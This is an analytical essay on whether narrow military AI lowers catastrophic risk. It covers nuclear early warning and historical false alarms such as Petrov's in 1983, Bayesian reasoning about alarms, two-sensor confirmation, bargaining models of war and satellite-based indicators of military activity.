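# Arguments that narrow military AI reduces catastrophic risk through better intelligence and precision

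## What the argument claims and what it would have to show

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for many bounded tasks, such as finding vehicles in drone video, sorting radar tracks, predicting when an engine part will fail and guiding an interceptor toward a missile. Narrow military AI means a system built for one such task that does not set its own goals. Some strategists, governments and armed forces argue that such systems lower catastrophic risk, the chance of mass death on the scale of a nuclear war or a large war between major powers. They say better software gives leaders a more accurate picture in a crisis, helps check arms control agreements, makes strikes more precise and stops incoming drones and missiles.

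The strongest version of the argument begins with how badly people perform under pressure. A leader who hears that missiles may be on their way could have only minutes to decide how to respond, relying on officers who may be exhausted or poorly trained. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that such people make mistakes that cost lives. Software that recognised a launch sooner would give the leader more time to think instead of reacting. Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, adds that armed forces want their systems to work and that leaders dislike limiting their own options, so both have strong reasons to keep unreliable software away from nuclear decisions. He also sets out the opposing case at length and concludes that nobody yet has the evidence to settle the matter.

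Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, offers a more conditional defence. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, treats AI as one more way of programming computers, which nuclear forces already use everywhere, so that everything depends on the job. He gives six conditions that make a nuclear use of AI less risky:

- mistakes cost little;
- commercial firms are pursuing something similar;
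- people have time to review the output;
- they can check it against a known truth;
- the rest of the system still works if the AI fails;
- some separate mechanism can contain the worst failure.

Predicting which missile part will wear out does well on these tests, but judging an adversary's intentions does poorly because nobody can check the answer in time. This is a problem for the optimists, since understanding adversaries better is among the largest benefits they claim.

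Governments and commissions have drawn up longer and looser lists. GC REAIM, a commission set up by the Dutch government, gave the fullest in its *Submission of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, sent to the United Nations in 2025. The list covers early warning, arms control verification, situational awareness, targeting precision and real-time threat detection. In the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), a summary of what member states told the Secretary-General, several states suggested that a clearer view of events could help de-escalate conflicts. The United Kingdom claimed a more accurate operational picture, fewer civilian casualties and quicker detection of treaty violations. The newest joint statement, *Pathways to Action*, came out of the REAIM summit on responsible military AI in February 2026. Spain's foreign ministry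 names 45 endorsing states in REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). China and the United States did not endorse it, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

These lists show what governments hope for, but they contain almost no measurements, and many of their claims are qualified with "may". The sources are also not all independent. UNODA's *Responsible by Design*, the UN disarmament office's account of a discussion with the commission, identifies Horowitz as a commissioner. In its final report, GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the commission wrote that militaries can realise the opportunities only if they address the risks, and it asked states for a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), a retired American lieutenant general, grants most of the same benefits in *Artificial Intelligence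 and Nuclear Command and Control*, but judges that the dangers of faster nuclear decisions, or of less human involvement in them, probably outweigh the gains.

### Narrow tools and general-purpose models

A face-recognition program, which takes a photograph and returns a possible name, is a clear case of a narrow tool. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) uses the one Clearview AI offered to Ukraine as its example, and contrasts it with MetaConstellation, a platform from the software company Palantir. MetaConstellation collects satellite images, radar, ship-tracking signals and social media posts, runs separate models on each, and lets an officer ask questions about all of it in plain English. A large language model is broader still, since the same model can summarise a report, write code or propose a plan, depending on the instruction.

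The systems that armed forces fielded in 2026 often combine the two. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 for a very narrow task, searching drone footage for possible militant hideouts. Palantir then widened it to collate many sources and recommend moves, and in late 2024 developers merged Anthropic's language model Claude into it, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* says that Claude put intelligence reports into plain language and that a human officer reviewed the system's recommendations. The combined system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* This record is not simply evidence for or against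 narrow AI. Wood and his co-authors sensibly conclude that people should judge each system on its own instead of arguing about "AI" in general.

Some proposals that sound like the narrow case fall outside it. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to use AI, including language models, to estimate how an adversary would react to an attack. In his hypothetical example, the United States destroys a Chinese naval base with conventional weapons, and the model estimates a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these figures as one input among several. But Peters calls such contingencies largely unprecedented, so no record exists for testing whether the estimates are accurate.

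A narrow program that only labels vehicles in video has no plans of its own, so the fear of a machine that pursues its own ends hardly applies to it. But the ordinary dangers of error, misuse and rivalry remain. Horowitz observes that engineers would have to train a nuclear warning system on simulated attacks, because there is no large collection of real ones. An adversary might also corrupt the data or spoof the sensors. A government planning an attack can misuse the same accurate software for finding missile launchers that helps a government fearing one. Rivalry can lead to escalation even when the AI works as intended. Lin imagines an AI with authority to launch non-nuclear attacks on satellites. If those satellites also serve the other side's nuclear forces, that side could take the attack as a strategic threat, even though no AI has any control over nuclear weapons.

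### The terms of the dispute

Miscalculation means starting or escalating a war because of a false belief about an adversary's actions, strength or intentions. It is the danger that better information could most plausibly reduce. If a government understands its opponent perfectly and still chooses war, it has not miscalculated, and better sensors would not prevent that war.

Strategic stability is a condition in which no side feels pressed to strike first, even in a crisis. War can still happen, but only because a state wants it. Stability rests largely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. A state that is sure it could retaliate can wait to see whether a warning is real, but doubt gives it a reason to fire early.

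Most of these tools are decision support systems, software that combines data and offers assessments, targets or options to a human who decides. That person may be prone to automation bias, accepting the output without enough checking, or to algorithm aversion, distrusting it even when it is accurate. Horowitz expects armed forces to go through both. In his model, people first expect more of a new technology than it can deliver, then become disappointed and trust it less than it deserves, and form accurate expectations only with experience. He cites a survey from almost a decade ago in which soldiers who call in air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones even when the two had identical capabilities.

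### Four routes from better software to lower risk

Each claimed benefit is a chain that runs from technical performance through a human decision to a lower chance of disaster.

The argument from better intelligence is that software sifts satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals and flags changes, which analysts turn into an assessment. The assessment gives a leader a more accurate view of the adversary and so prevents a war that a false belief would have started. The weak point is that faster detection gives a leader longer to think only if nobody uses the time saved to act sooner. The United Kingdom praises the accurate picture in its submission, but also warns there that these technologies are likely to compress decision times dramatically.

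**Verification.** The software compares images of missile bases or factories over months and flags anything odd for inspectors to investigate. Governments become more confident that the other side is keeping its word, so they accept weapons limits they would otherwise refuse. This route fits Lin's conditions fairly well because people have time to review the software's output and can often find out whether it was right. It is also the longest of the four routes, and it works only if states already want an agreement.

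**Precision.** Better target recognition and guidance let a commander use a smaller weapon, or call off a strike on seeing civilians nearby. Fewer civilians die if the commander has the right target, but a precise weapon aimed at the wrong building still kills the people inside, as the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, showed. Sparing civilians is reason enough to want such tools, but it is not the same as lowering the chance of nuclear or great-power war. The argument for that also needs the premise that limited damage gives the adversary less reason to escalate, meaning to use more force or a more serious kind of force. The states in the United Nations summary argue at some length that precision spares civilians, but say little about whether it makes such a war less likely.

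**Defence.** A system distinguishes an incoming drone or missile from background clutter, and either an operator approves the shot or the system fires under rules that people set beforehand. When the attack fails, the government has lost nothing and is under less pressure to retaliate. Protecting nuclear forces could also reduce nuclear risk. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) lists more resilient second-strike forces and better early warning among the ways well-implemented AI could do this. People mostly make their decisions in advance, when they choose the rules, because the engagement may last only seconds. The adversary's view also matters, because defences look more threatening to a state that fears an attack by the side they protect.

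### Adding up the effects

A rough sum keeps these claims honest. The yearly risk of catastrophe is about equal to the number of serious crises in a year times the chance that any one of them escalates to catastrophe:

yearly risk ≈ N × p

The approximation holds when p is small. A false alarm in peacetime counts as a separate crisis. The numbers below are invented, and only the comparison between the rows matters.

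| Case | Crises per year (N) | Chance each ends in catastrophe (p) | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new tool | 0.5 | 1% | 0.5% |
| Clearer picture, same behaviour | 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Clearer picture, bolder leaders | 1.5 | 0.5% | 0.75% |
| Fewer disputes, but exposed nuclear forces | 0.4 | 1.5% | 0.6% |

In the second row, the tool works as its advocates hope and halves the yearly risk from 0.5 to 0.25 percent. This is a large gain over time, because it cuts the risk over fifty years from about 22 percent to about 12. In the third row, the tool works just as well, but leaders who trust it enter confrontations they would once have avoided, and the risk ends up higher than at the start. In the last row, there are fewer crises, but each is more dangerous, because better verification prevents some disputes while the same sensors make missile launchers easier to find.

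A tool that cuts p by a fifth loses its whole benefit if crises become a quarter more frequent, and a tool that cuts p in half loses it if they double. But some crises are less dangerous than others. If a tool adds only minor confrontations, the average p falls as N rises, and the harm is smaller than in the table.

An optimist therefore has to show much more than accuracy. The software must work in the field against an opponent who is trying to fool it. Its users must neither accept its output uncritically nor ignore it, and their leaders must use the improvement to be more patient rather than to take more risks. Rivals may also respond in ways that undo the gain.

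### Compared with what

A tool can reduce risk without being flawless. The fair comparison is between the risk with the tool and the risk without it, when tired, hurried people rely on older machines that also fail. The Soviet false alarm of 1983, for example, came from a warning system that used no machine learning. A critic who lists the ways an algorithm might err also needs to ask how often the present arrangement errs.

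Testing software alone against people alone can just as easily bias the comparison in favour of the machine, because decision support combines the two, and the pair can do worse than the person. Horowitz cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people did a monitoring task with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those without the aid did better. Those with it missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its advice even when their training and other, fully valid indicators contradicted it. We cannot infer from one laboratory task how a missile-warning crew would behave, but the result shows that adding an accurate machine to a human does not always make the team more accurate.

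The answer will probably also differ from state to state. Horowitz expects governments that trust their second-strike forces to be the most careful with AI, because they have the least need to take risks with it. He suggests that governments that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, may find automation more tempting despite its flaws. If he is right, the states with the most to fear from a false alarm are also the most likely to adopt the riskier tools.

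## How AI could reduce false alarms of nuclear attack

Early warning systems are the satellites, radars and procedures that detect and assess a missile attack in progress. They can miss a real attack or report one that isn't happening. A false alarm could lead a government to start a nuclear war while believing it was retaliating. The United States and the Soviet Union each had several false alarms during the Cold War. Proponents of military AI hope that better software will make them rarer and easier to recognise.

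### From a rocket plume to a leader's decision

Infrared satellites normally give the first warning of a missile launch by detecting the hot gas from the rocket engine. Sunlight reflected off clouds can look similar to their sensors, so engineers filter the light. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, explain that the filters pass only wavelengths that water vapour and carbon dioxide in the air absorb. Most reflected sunlight crosses the lower atmosphere twice and is weakened by this absorption, while a missile's plume becomes visible once the missile has climbed 10 to 15 kilometres. The filter reduces false alarms but delays detection by about a minute in a flight of 25 to 30 minutes.

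The American satellites of the Defense Support Program, first launched in 1970, added a second test, which checked whether a bright spot was moving. Each satellite spun once every ten seconds, sweeping a line of about 6,000 detectors across the Earth and measuring the light from squares roughly a kilometre wide. Software compared each bright square with the same square ten seconds earlier and later, because a missile would usually have moved in that time while a patch of glare stayed in place. Automatic classification of launches is therefore decades older than modern AI. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the United States retired the last two of these satellites in September 2026. Newer infrared satellites carry on the work.

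Ground radars detect the missile once it rises above their horizon. They measure its position and speed by bouncing radio waves off it, so their readings don't depend on the infrared data. Software then matches the satellite and radar tracks that belong to the same object and determines whether it is a missile, what type it is, and where it is going. Officers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, weigh this against intelligence about the political situation and pass their assessment to the president. Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, gives the total flight time as 8 to 35 minutes, depending on the trajectory.

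The United States keeps the option of launching its own missiles before incoming ones land, which gives it half an hour to act. According to *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023), the launch sequence takes at least five of those minutes, leaving at most 25 to detect and assess a possible attack, reach the president and decide whether to launch. In the paper's fictional scenario, based on open sources, a warning operator has less than two minutes to evaluate an alarm and report it.

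Soviet leaders planned to wait longer. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a conference call in which they could issue a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order but did not order a launch. The General Staff then expected to wait for evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Russian doctrine has explicitly allowed launch on warning alone since 2020, though Podvig suspects that the basic procedure has not changed.

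Machine learning could help at several points in this chain. A program trained on years of infrared images might separate plumes from glare better than a fixed rule, and another might match tracks or identify missile types. There is little public evidence that anyone relies on such programs for nuclear warning. The US Space Force is replacing its ground software with a system called FORGE. According to Sodders's *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, FORGE processes all the satellite data centrally, and ground radar data will be added later. Space Operations Command accepted FORGE's data processing for one warning squadron in September 2025 and said that it improved speed and accuracy, but neither its account nor Sodders's mentions machine learning.

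In September 2026 the Pentagon asked companies to propose AI that would combine video, radar, satellite images and intelligence reports into alerts with confidence scores. It wants results within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). The alerts could go to a human analyst or straight into automated systems. The request covers missile defence and threats in space, not the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

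### The alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the Soviet satellite warning centre south of Moscow. Its Oko ("eye") satellites had entered service only nine months earlier. They watched the American missile fields from a low angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. Relations with the United States were very tense, and Soviet leaders feared that a NATO exercise due that autumn might be cover for an invasion.

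The computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. The alarm went automatically to higher command centres. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but the picture from the satellite's sensors did not confirm a launch. Petrov reported that the alarm was false.

He later gave several reasons. He thought the Americans would not attack out of the blue, and that if they did, they would fire far more than five missiles. The warning system was new and had given false alarms before. The ground radars also showed no sign of an attack, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*.

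Forden and colleagues reconstructed the probable cause from the satellite's orbit. When the alarm went off, the satellite, a missile base in Montana and the sun were in a straight line. High clouds over the base probably reflected sunlight towards the satellite. Because the clouds were above most of the air that would have absorbed this light, the filter did little to dim it. The designers had chosen a low viewing angle to keep sunlight out, but at that angle the reflection went straight into the sensor. A Soviet commission also blamed the software for mishandling the signal in difficult light. Programmers rewrote the software, and the next year the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a different angle.

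Podvig thinks that popular accounts crediting Petrov with preventing a nuclear war exaggerate the danger. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and nothing suggests that its officers were about to treat this one as real. Even if they had, the most they could have sought at that stage was the preliminary command. Petrov's judgment was still correct, and how his superiors treated him matters for anyone who relies on human checks. According to RFE/RL, they praised him at first and later reprimanded him over paperwork.

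### Which false alarms better software would catch

American crews had similar scares. In 1960 a radar warning system mistook the rising moon for a Soviet missile attack. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape of a massive Soviet strike into a live computer at the Cheyenne Mountain command centre in Colorado, and missile crews across the Great Plains prepared to launch. Officials discovered the mistake when they looked at the raw satellite data, which showed no launches. A faulty computer chip caused further false warnings in June 1980.

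Better pattern recognition might well have prevented the alarms of 1960 and 1983, when software misread natural phenomena. It would not have prevented the alarm caused by the training tape, which was made to imitate an attack as closely as possible, so even a perfect classifier would have labelled it an attack. The Soviet Union had a similar false alarm in January 1978, when a commander showing a radar site to a visiting official ran its computer in training mode without telling anyone. The false data showed missiles coming from China, and officers called off the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

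In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket to study the Northern Lights, and on Russian radar it closely resembled a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice apparently never reached the radar operators. Forden and colleagues think that Russia's satellites reassured its leaders by showing no launches from the American missile fields.

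Sankaran proposes training an AI on past false alarms so that it could generate arguments, during a crisis, that a warning is mistaken. But there have been few serious false alarms, and they have little in common. A simpler program could run checks based on each one, such as calculating whether the sun is in line with the satellite and the missile field, searching for any computer in training mode, and looking up announced rocket launches. These checks do not require an example of a nuclear attack, and most do not require machine learning. They are probably the safest way for software to reduce false alarms, provided that no one treats a failure to find an error as proof that the attack is real.

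### How far to believe an alarm

Nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms. Bayes' rule shows why. Let p be the chance of an attack in a given alert window before any alarm sounds, which statisticians call the prior. Let d be the chance that the system detects an attack that is under way, and f the chance that it raises an alarm when there is none. Then:

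P(attack given an alarm) = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose, for illustration, that one in a million time windows contains an attack, and that a warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and has a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. Over a million windows, the system would produce about 1,000 false alarms and, almost certainly, one true one, so only about 0.1 percent of alarms would be real. Even that figure is too high, because if each window lasts ten minutes, one attack per million windows means a nuclear attack about every nineteen years.

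| Warning | Chance it is real, prior of one in a million | Chance it is real, prior of one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.1% | 50% |
| One sensor with a tenth of the false positives | 1% | 91% |
| Two sensors agree, errors independent | 50% | 99.9% |
| Two sensors agree, 1% of errors shared | 9% | 99% |
| Two sensors agree, 10% of errors shared | 1% | 91% |

Even with a tenfold cut in false positives, 99 in 100 alarms would still be false. Requiring confirmation from a second sensor of ordinary quality would reduce false alarms far more, because both sensors would have to give a false alarm in the same window, which happens by chance once in a million windows. The two sensors together would miss slightly more attacks, confirming 98 percent of real ones instead of 99 percent.

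That gain depends almost entirely on the two sensors' errors being independent. In the fourth row, the second sensor repeats one in a hundred of the first sensor's false alarms, which lowers the chance that a joint alarm is real from 50 percent to 9 percent. If it repeats one in ten, adding the second sensor helps no more than the tenfold improvement to the first.

The right-hand column shows a crisis in which leaders have come to believe that the chance of an attack in any window is one in a thousand. An alarm from a single sensor then looks as likely to be true as false, even though the equipment has not changed. If the adversary is not planning an attack, the alarm is still almost certainly false.

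Better software could make leaders more likely to act on a false alarm. If it cut false alarms to a tenth, an alarm during a crisis would appear 91 percent likely to be real. The overall danger from false alarms would then grow if leaders became more than ten times as likely to act on each one.

Petrov used the same kind of reasoning without the arithmetic. He thought a surprise attack unlikely, which lowers p, and he distrusted a new system, which raises f. The number of missiles reported fitted a malfunction better than an American first strike. The radars had detected nothing, which also suggested a false alarm, although they would have detected real missiles only some minutes after the satellites did. On the figures above, if one sensor raises an alarm and a second, independent sensor that should also have detected the attack stays silent, the alarm is real about once in 100,000 times.

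### Two sensors and one verdict

The American rule for confirming an attack, called dual phenomenology, follows from this arithmetic. It requires two physically different kinds of sensor to detect an incoming ballistic missile before a retaliatory launch. Sunlight on a cloud can set off an infrared satellite without producing a radar echo that looks like a warhead, and the moon can return a radar echo but has no rocket plume for the satellite to detect.

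Sensors that work on different physical principles may not give independent warnings if their data pass through the same computer. In 1979, a training tape simulated all the signals of an attack at once, and people identified the false alarm because they could still check the satellite data separately. In the scenario that Falcone and colleagues imagine, the operator can no longer check each alarm against the raw data. New machine-learning tools provide only the program's conclusion.

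China may be moving in this direction. The US Defense Department assesses that China uses infrared satellites and large radars so that it can counterstrike before an enemy's first warheads explode, so it has both kinds of sensor. But in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom (2026) found several studies by researchers linked to the Chinese military that use AI or other fusion methods to merge readings from many sensors into one verdict. Richter and Tom worry that an officer with minutes to spare would accept a high-confidence verdict without asking which sensors, if any, had agreed.

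Sensor fusion reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor, keeps working if a sensor fails and is faster. A good program can also weigh a faint plume against a strong radar track, which is more informative than a yes-or-no report from each sensor. The United States wants these benefits too, and FORGE's managers look forward to matching satellite detections with ground radar. The important questions are whether the system keeps the separate readings alongside the combined one, and whether someone has to look at them before reporting an attack.

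Nobody outside the Chinese system can be sure that China has no two-sensor rule. Richter and Tom say that research on sensor fusion does not prove the absence of such a rule, and they list signs that would point to one, such as separate algorithms for each type of sensor or fused results that serve only as advice. They found few such signs in Chinese journals. They did find research on the causes of infrared false alarms, and a 2021 article in the Chinese military's newspaper that cited the alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a warning against automated retaliation. Chinese experts plainly know about the problem. Richter and Tom infer that China would rather solve it with better technology than with rules that slow its response. That inference seems reasonable but far from certain.

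### The time that faster detection buys

The best argument for using AI here despite these worries is that faster detection could give a leader more time to decide, as Horowitz hopes. He draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgment and slow, deliberate thought. A few more minutes could allow more deliberate thought and reduce the pressure to launch in response to a false warning.

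It is hard for AI to add minutes of warning, however. Software cannot detect a plume before the missile has climbed out of the thickest air, or extend a radar's view over the horizon. Replacing the operator's assessment entirely with a program would remove a human check and give the president less than two extra minutes, according to figures from Falcone and colleagues. Sankaran expects only incremental gains in speed, because the American system is already highly automated. Still, an extra minute would help when a missile fired from a nearby submarine may arrive in eight. It would help most if people used it to wait for the second sensor. The Soviet satellites of 1983 were supposed to extend the warning from about 15 minutes to about 30, so a leader who waited for the radars would have used up half of it.

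A change of policy could give leaders much more time than software could. James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, proposed letting the president order a delayed strike. The strike would go ahead even if the president died, but the president could cancel it if the warning proved false. Falcone and colleagues support the idea but admit that an enemy might convincingly fake an attack and cut communications before the cancellation got through. Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, thinks AI could make warning safer, and he too wants states to stop relying on launch on warning so that leaders have time to question the AI's output.

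Horowitz also argues that armed forces want systems that work, and he cites their strict testing as evidence. Difficulty validating AI is already a major obstacle to the American military's adoption of it. This is a good reason to doubt that generals will hand nuclear warning to an untested program. But a warning system can fail by missing an attack or by raising a false alarm, and reducing the risk of the first usually increases the risk of the second. A force that fears losing its missiles on the ground may reasonably accept more false alarms. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI whose authors, unlike American military analysts, worried mainly about missed attacks.

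Testing also has limits. Engineers must train a warning program on simulated attacks, and the intelligence used to simulate the adversary's missiles may be wrong. Falcone and colleagues point out that a program trained on known Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one. Rautenbach adds that image classifiers have failed when someone merely rotated the object in the picture.

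The prospects are better for reducing false alarms, since there is plenty of real data from days without an attack. Russian satellites send nearly all their raw data to the ground, and by 2000 this had given Russia more than 15 years of records of clouds, sunlight and other natural sources of error. A program could learn a great deal from such an archive, but it would still be weakest on rare coincidences like the one in 1983. To show directly, with 95 percent confidence, that a system gives a false alarm less than once in a million ten-minute windows, engineers would need about three million windows, or 57 years, without one.

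Those records would not prepare a program for an enemy trying to deceive it. Falcone and colleagues expect a major nuclear power to use false data mainly to hide its missiles, and a terrorist group or a weaker state to fake an attack in the hope of starting a war between others. Two independent sensors are a good defence against someone who can tamper with only one of them, but offer little protection against an intruder in the software that combines their data.

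### When trust runs ahead of performance

Horowitz describes a cycle of trust in which the greatest danger to strategic stability comes at the start, when people trust AI more than it deserves. His example of excessive trust is the American Patriot missile crews who fired on friendly forces in 2003 after relying on a false identification. His example of too little trust is from the American Civil War, when Union generals kept their soldiers on muzzle-loading rifles although better ones were available.

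Too little trust in early-warning software would also be dangerous, because officers might ignore a program that had correctly identified a false alarm. But Horowitz suggests that trusting the software slightly less than it deserves could be useful in early warning specifically, as a hedge against automation bias. He does not say how an armed force could keep its crews slightly distrustful, and the history of Soviet early warning suggests this would be difficult. Podvig lists the Soviet system's poor reliability among the reasons its false alarms did not become dangerous. Operators knew that it often failed, so they looked for a fault before they believed in an attack. A system that went twenty years without a false alarm would be better in almost every way, but its operators would have little reason to doubt its next alarm.

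## How better intelligence could prevent misreading an adversary in a crisis

Stanislav Petrov dismissed the 1983 alarm partly because he did not believe the Americans would attack out of the blue. He was judging the adversary as well as the equipment. Leaders make similar judgments throughout a crisis, usually long before anyone launches a missile. They estimate how strong the other side is, how much it cares about the dispute and what it will do next. Whether software could prevent wars by improving these estimates depends on why governments go to war.

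### Why governments fight when a deal would cost less

If two governments could foresee the result of a war, both would do better to agree to that result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked what stops rational leaders from making such deals. He imagined two players dividing $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth an average of $30 to each player, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than that.

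Leaders can miss these deals because each side has private information about its strength and willingness to fight, and has reasons to misrepresent both. A weak state may win concessions by looking strong, while a strong one may hide its best weapons to keep the advantage of surprise. Because of these incentives, simply asking an adversary doesn't help. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders knew that a bluffing Russia would have said the same. Their foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

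Actions are more informative than words if a bluffer would be unwilling to take them. Fearon's examples include mobilising troops, building weapons and supporting forces abroad. Satellites can photograph traces of many of these actions, and better surveillance could help most in detecting them. But mobilising troops to show resolve also brings the two armies closer to war.

### What a better estimate changes

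Suppose country A believes it has a 95 percent chance of winning, while country B has quietly retrained its army and correctly thinks the odds are even. The prize is still $100 and war still costs each side $20. A expects $75 from fighting and B expects $30, and neither will accept less. Together they want $105, so no division of the $100 satisfies both. If A's analysts notice the retraining and lower their estimate, a deal becomes possible.

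| A's estimate of its chance of winning | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Deals both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $75 | $70 | None |
| 80% | $60 | $70 | A gets $60 to $70 |
| 50% | $30 | $70 | A gets $30 to $70 |

More generally, let p be A's estimate of its own chance of winning and r be B's estimate of its own. Let c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> be the costs of war to each side as a share of the prize. If neither side likes gambling for its own sake, a peaceful deal exists when:

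p + r − 1 < c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>

The left side measures the two countries' combined overconfidence. In the example the costs add up to 0.4, so a deal is possible as long as A's estimate is below 90 percent, and intelligence does not have to be perfect to prevent this war.

The same formula shows why better intelligence would reduce nuclear risk mostly indirectly. The left side can never exceed 1, so if the combined costs of war exceed the value of the whole prize, no misjudgment of strength could make war look better than every available deal. The costs of an all-out nuclear war would surely be that high. Overconfidence is more likely to start a smaller war between nuclear powers, which might then escalate.

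Fearon's historical case is close to the first row of the table. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had repeatedly offered compromises, but Russia, confident of its strength, had conceded little. Japanese leaders could not correct Russia's misjudgment, because Russia would not have believed their boasts and explaining their war plan would have ruined it.

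Japan also had a far better intelligence service, which it used to plan an effective attack. Peace would have benefited most from better intelligence in St. Petersburg, where leaders were overconfident.

### Wars that clearer information would not prevent

Some wars start even though both sides understand each other perfectly, because of a commitment problem: a deal would suit both sides, but neither can trust the other to keep it. No court or police force can hold a government to its promises, so a state that grows stronger can demand new terms.

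Suppose the two countries divide $100 this year and another $100 next year, and that whoever wins a war takes everything from then on. B has a 70 percent chance of winning this year but only a 10 percent chance next year, because A is rearming. Fighting now is worth $120 to B, which is 70 percent of $200 ($140) minus the $20 cost of fighting. Even if A offered B the entire $100 this year, B would be too weak to resist next year and A would take everything. B would then get only $100 in all, so it attacks.

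Both A and B could do better by making a deal than by fighting. If B received $70 each year and A received $30, B would have $140 and A $60 over two years, compared with $120 and $40 from war. Both governments can work this out, but A cannot bind itself to hand over $70 next year. More accurate intelligence about A's rearmament would only confirm B's reason to attack.

The advantage of striking first creates a similar problem. If each side has a 75 percent chance of winning when it attacks first, each expects $55 from a surprise attack and needs at least that much to stay peaceful, but there is again only $100 to share. Fearon doubts that this advantage is often large enough to cause a war by itself. He thinks it more often narrows the range of acceptable deals, which makes any misjudgment of strength or resolve more dangerous. Surveillance that lets a state find its opponent's nuclear forces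 could therefore correct some false beliefs while making others more dangerous.

Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's view that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, one fought to stop a rival from growing stronger. If Taylor was even half right, better intelligence would fail to prevent a large share of great-power wars.

### From daily images to a warning

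NATO is testing software called SINBAD (Smart Indicators and Warning Broad Area Detection) that could supply better estimates. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO's Two Strategic Commands Help Field SINBAD to Assess Commercial Monitoring* (2026), it flags visible changes such as new construction and unusual concentrations of vehicles. These changes can appear in supply depots and ports well before troops move.

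Planet Labs supplies daily satellite images of garrisons, ports, airfields and logistics sites, and radar satellites add coverage through cloud. Software compares the new images with a baseline of normal activity, drawn from more than nine years of data according to NATO Allied Command Transformation, and alerts analysts to irregularities. The analysts decide what a change probably means, perhaps using other intelligence, and advise commanders and governments. Planet presents this as a shift from watching chosen targets to searching broad areas for anything unusual, according to Via Satellite's *Planet Wins New NATO Intelligence Deal* (2025).

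After American experiments in 2021, General Glen VanHerck, then head of US Northern Command, described software that learns the average number of cars in a particular car park. It raises an alert when the number changes, so that analysts can point another satellite at the site. In *US Military Global Information Dominance Experiments*, VanHerck says that this gave warning days ahead, instead of minutes or hours. He hoped that such tools would help leaders avoid war, according to Breaking Defense. Days of notice would be far more useful than the minute or two that software might add to missile warning, because diplomats would have time to act.

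An unusual reading can be harmless, though. Suppose the daily number of cars in a garrison's car park follows a bell curve with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 20. An alert set at 260 cars would go off by chance about once every two years. But software monitoring 5,000 such sites would produce about seven chance alerts every day, in addition to those caused by holidays, exercises and road repairs. Analysts can reduce the number by looking for several sites that change together. Even then, an adversary that holds a large exercise every autumn makes large autumn movements look normal.

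In its May 2026 account, NATO called SINBAD a pilot and said it was still assessing how well the system works. The account gives no figures for correct warnings, missed events or false alerts. VanHerck's experiments were also trials. They show that the tools can produce alerts, but not that an alert led any leader to avoid a war.

### Submarines and Russian nuclear threats

The clearest example of images helping people judge a threat did not need AI. *Using emerging technology for escalation management*, by Jamie Withorne of the University of Oslo, examines satellite images of Gadzhiyevo, the home port of the Northern Fleet's ballistic missile submarines. These submarines are part of Russia's second-strike force, and if Russia were preparing for nuclear war, it would probably want more of them at sea, where they are harder to destroy.

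On 23 February 2022, the day before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five of the seven operational submarines were in port. Three days later, a radar image suggested that only two were still there. In October 2022, when Russia threatened to use a dirty bomb, one or two were in port. Withorne concludes that large deployments made the threats more credible both times. When the threats picked up again in March 2023, three or four submarines were in port, a normal number, which helped to discredit the threats.

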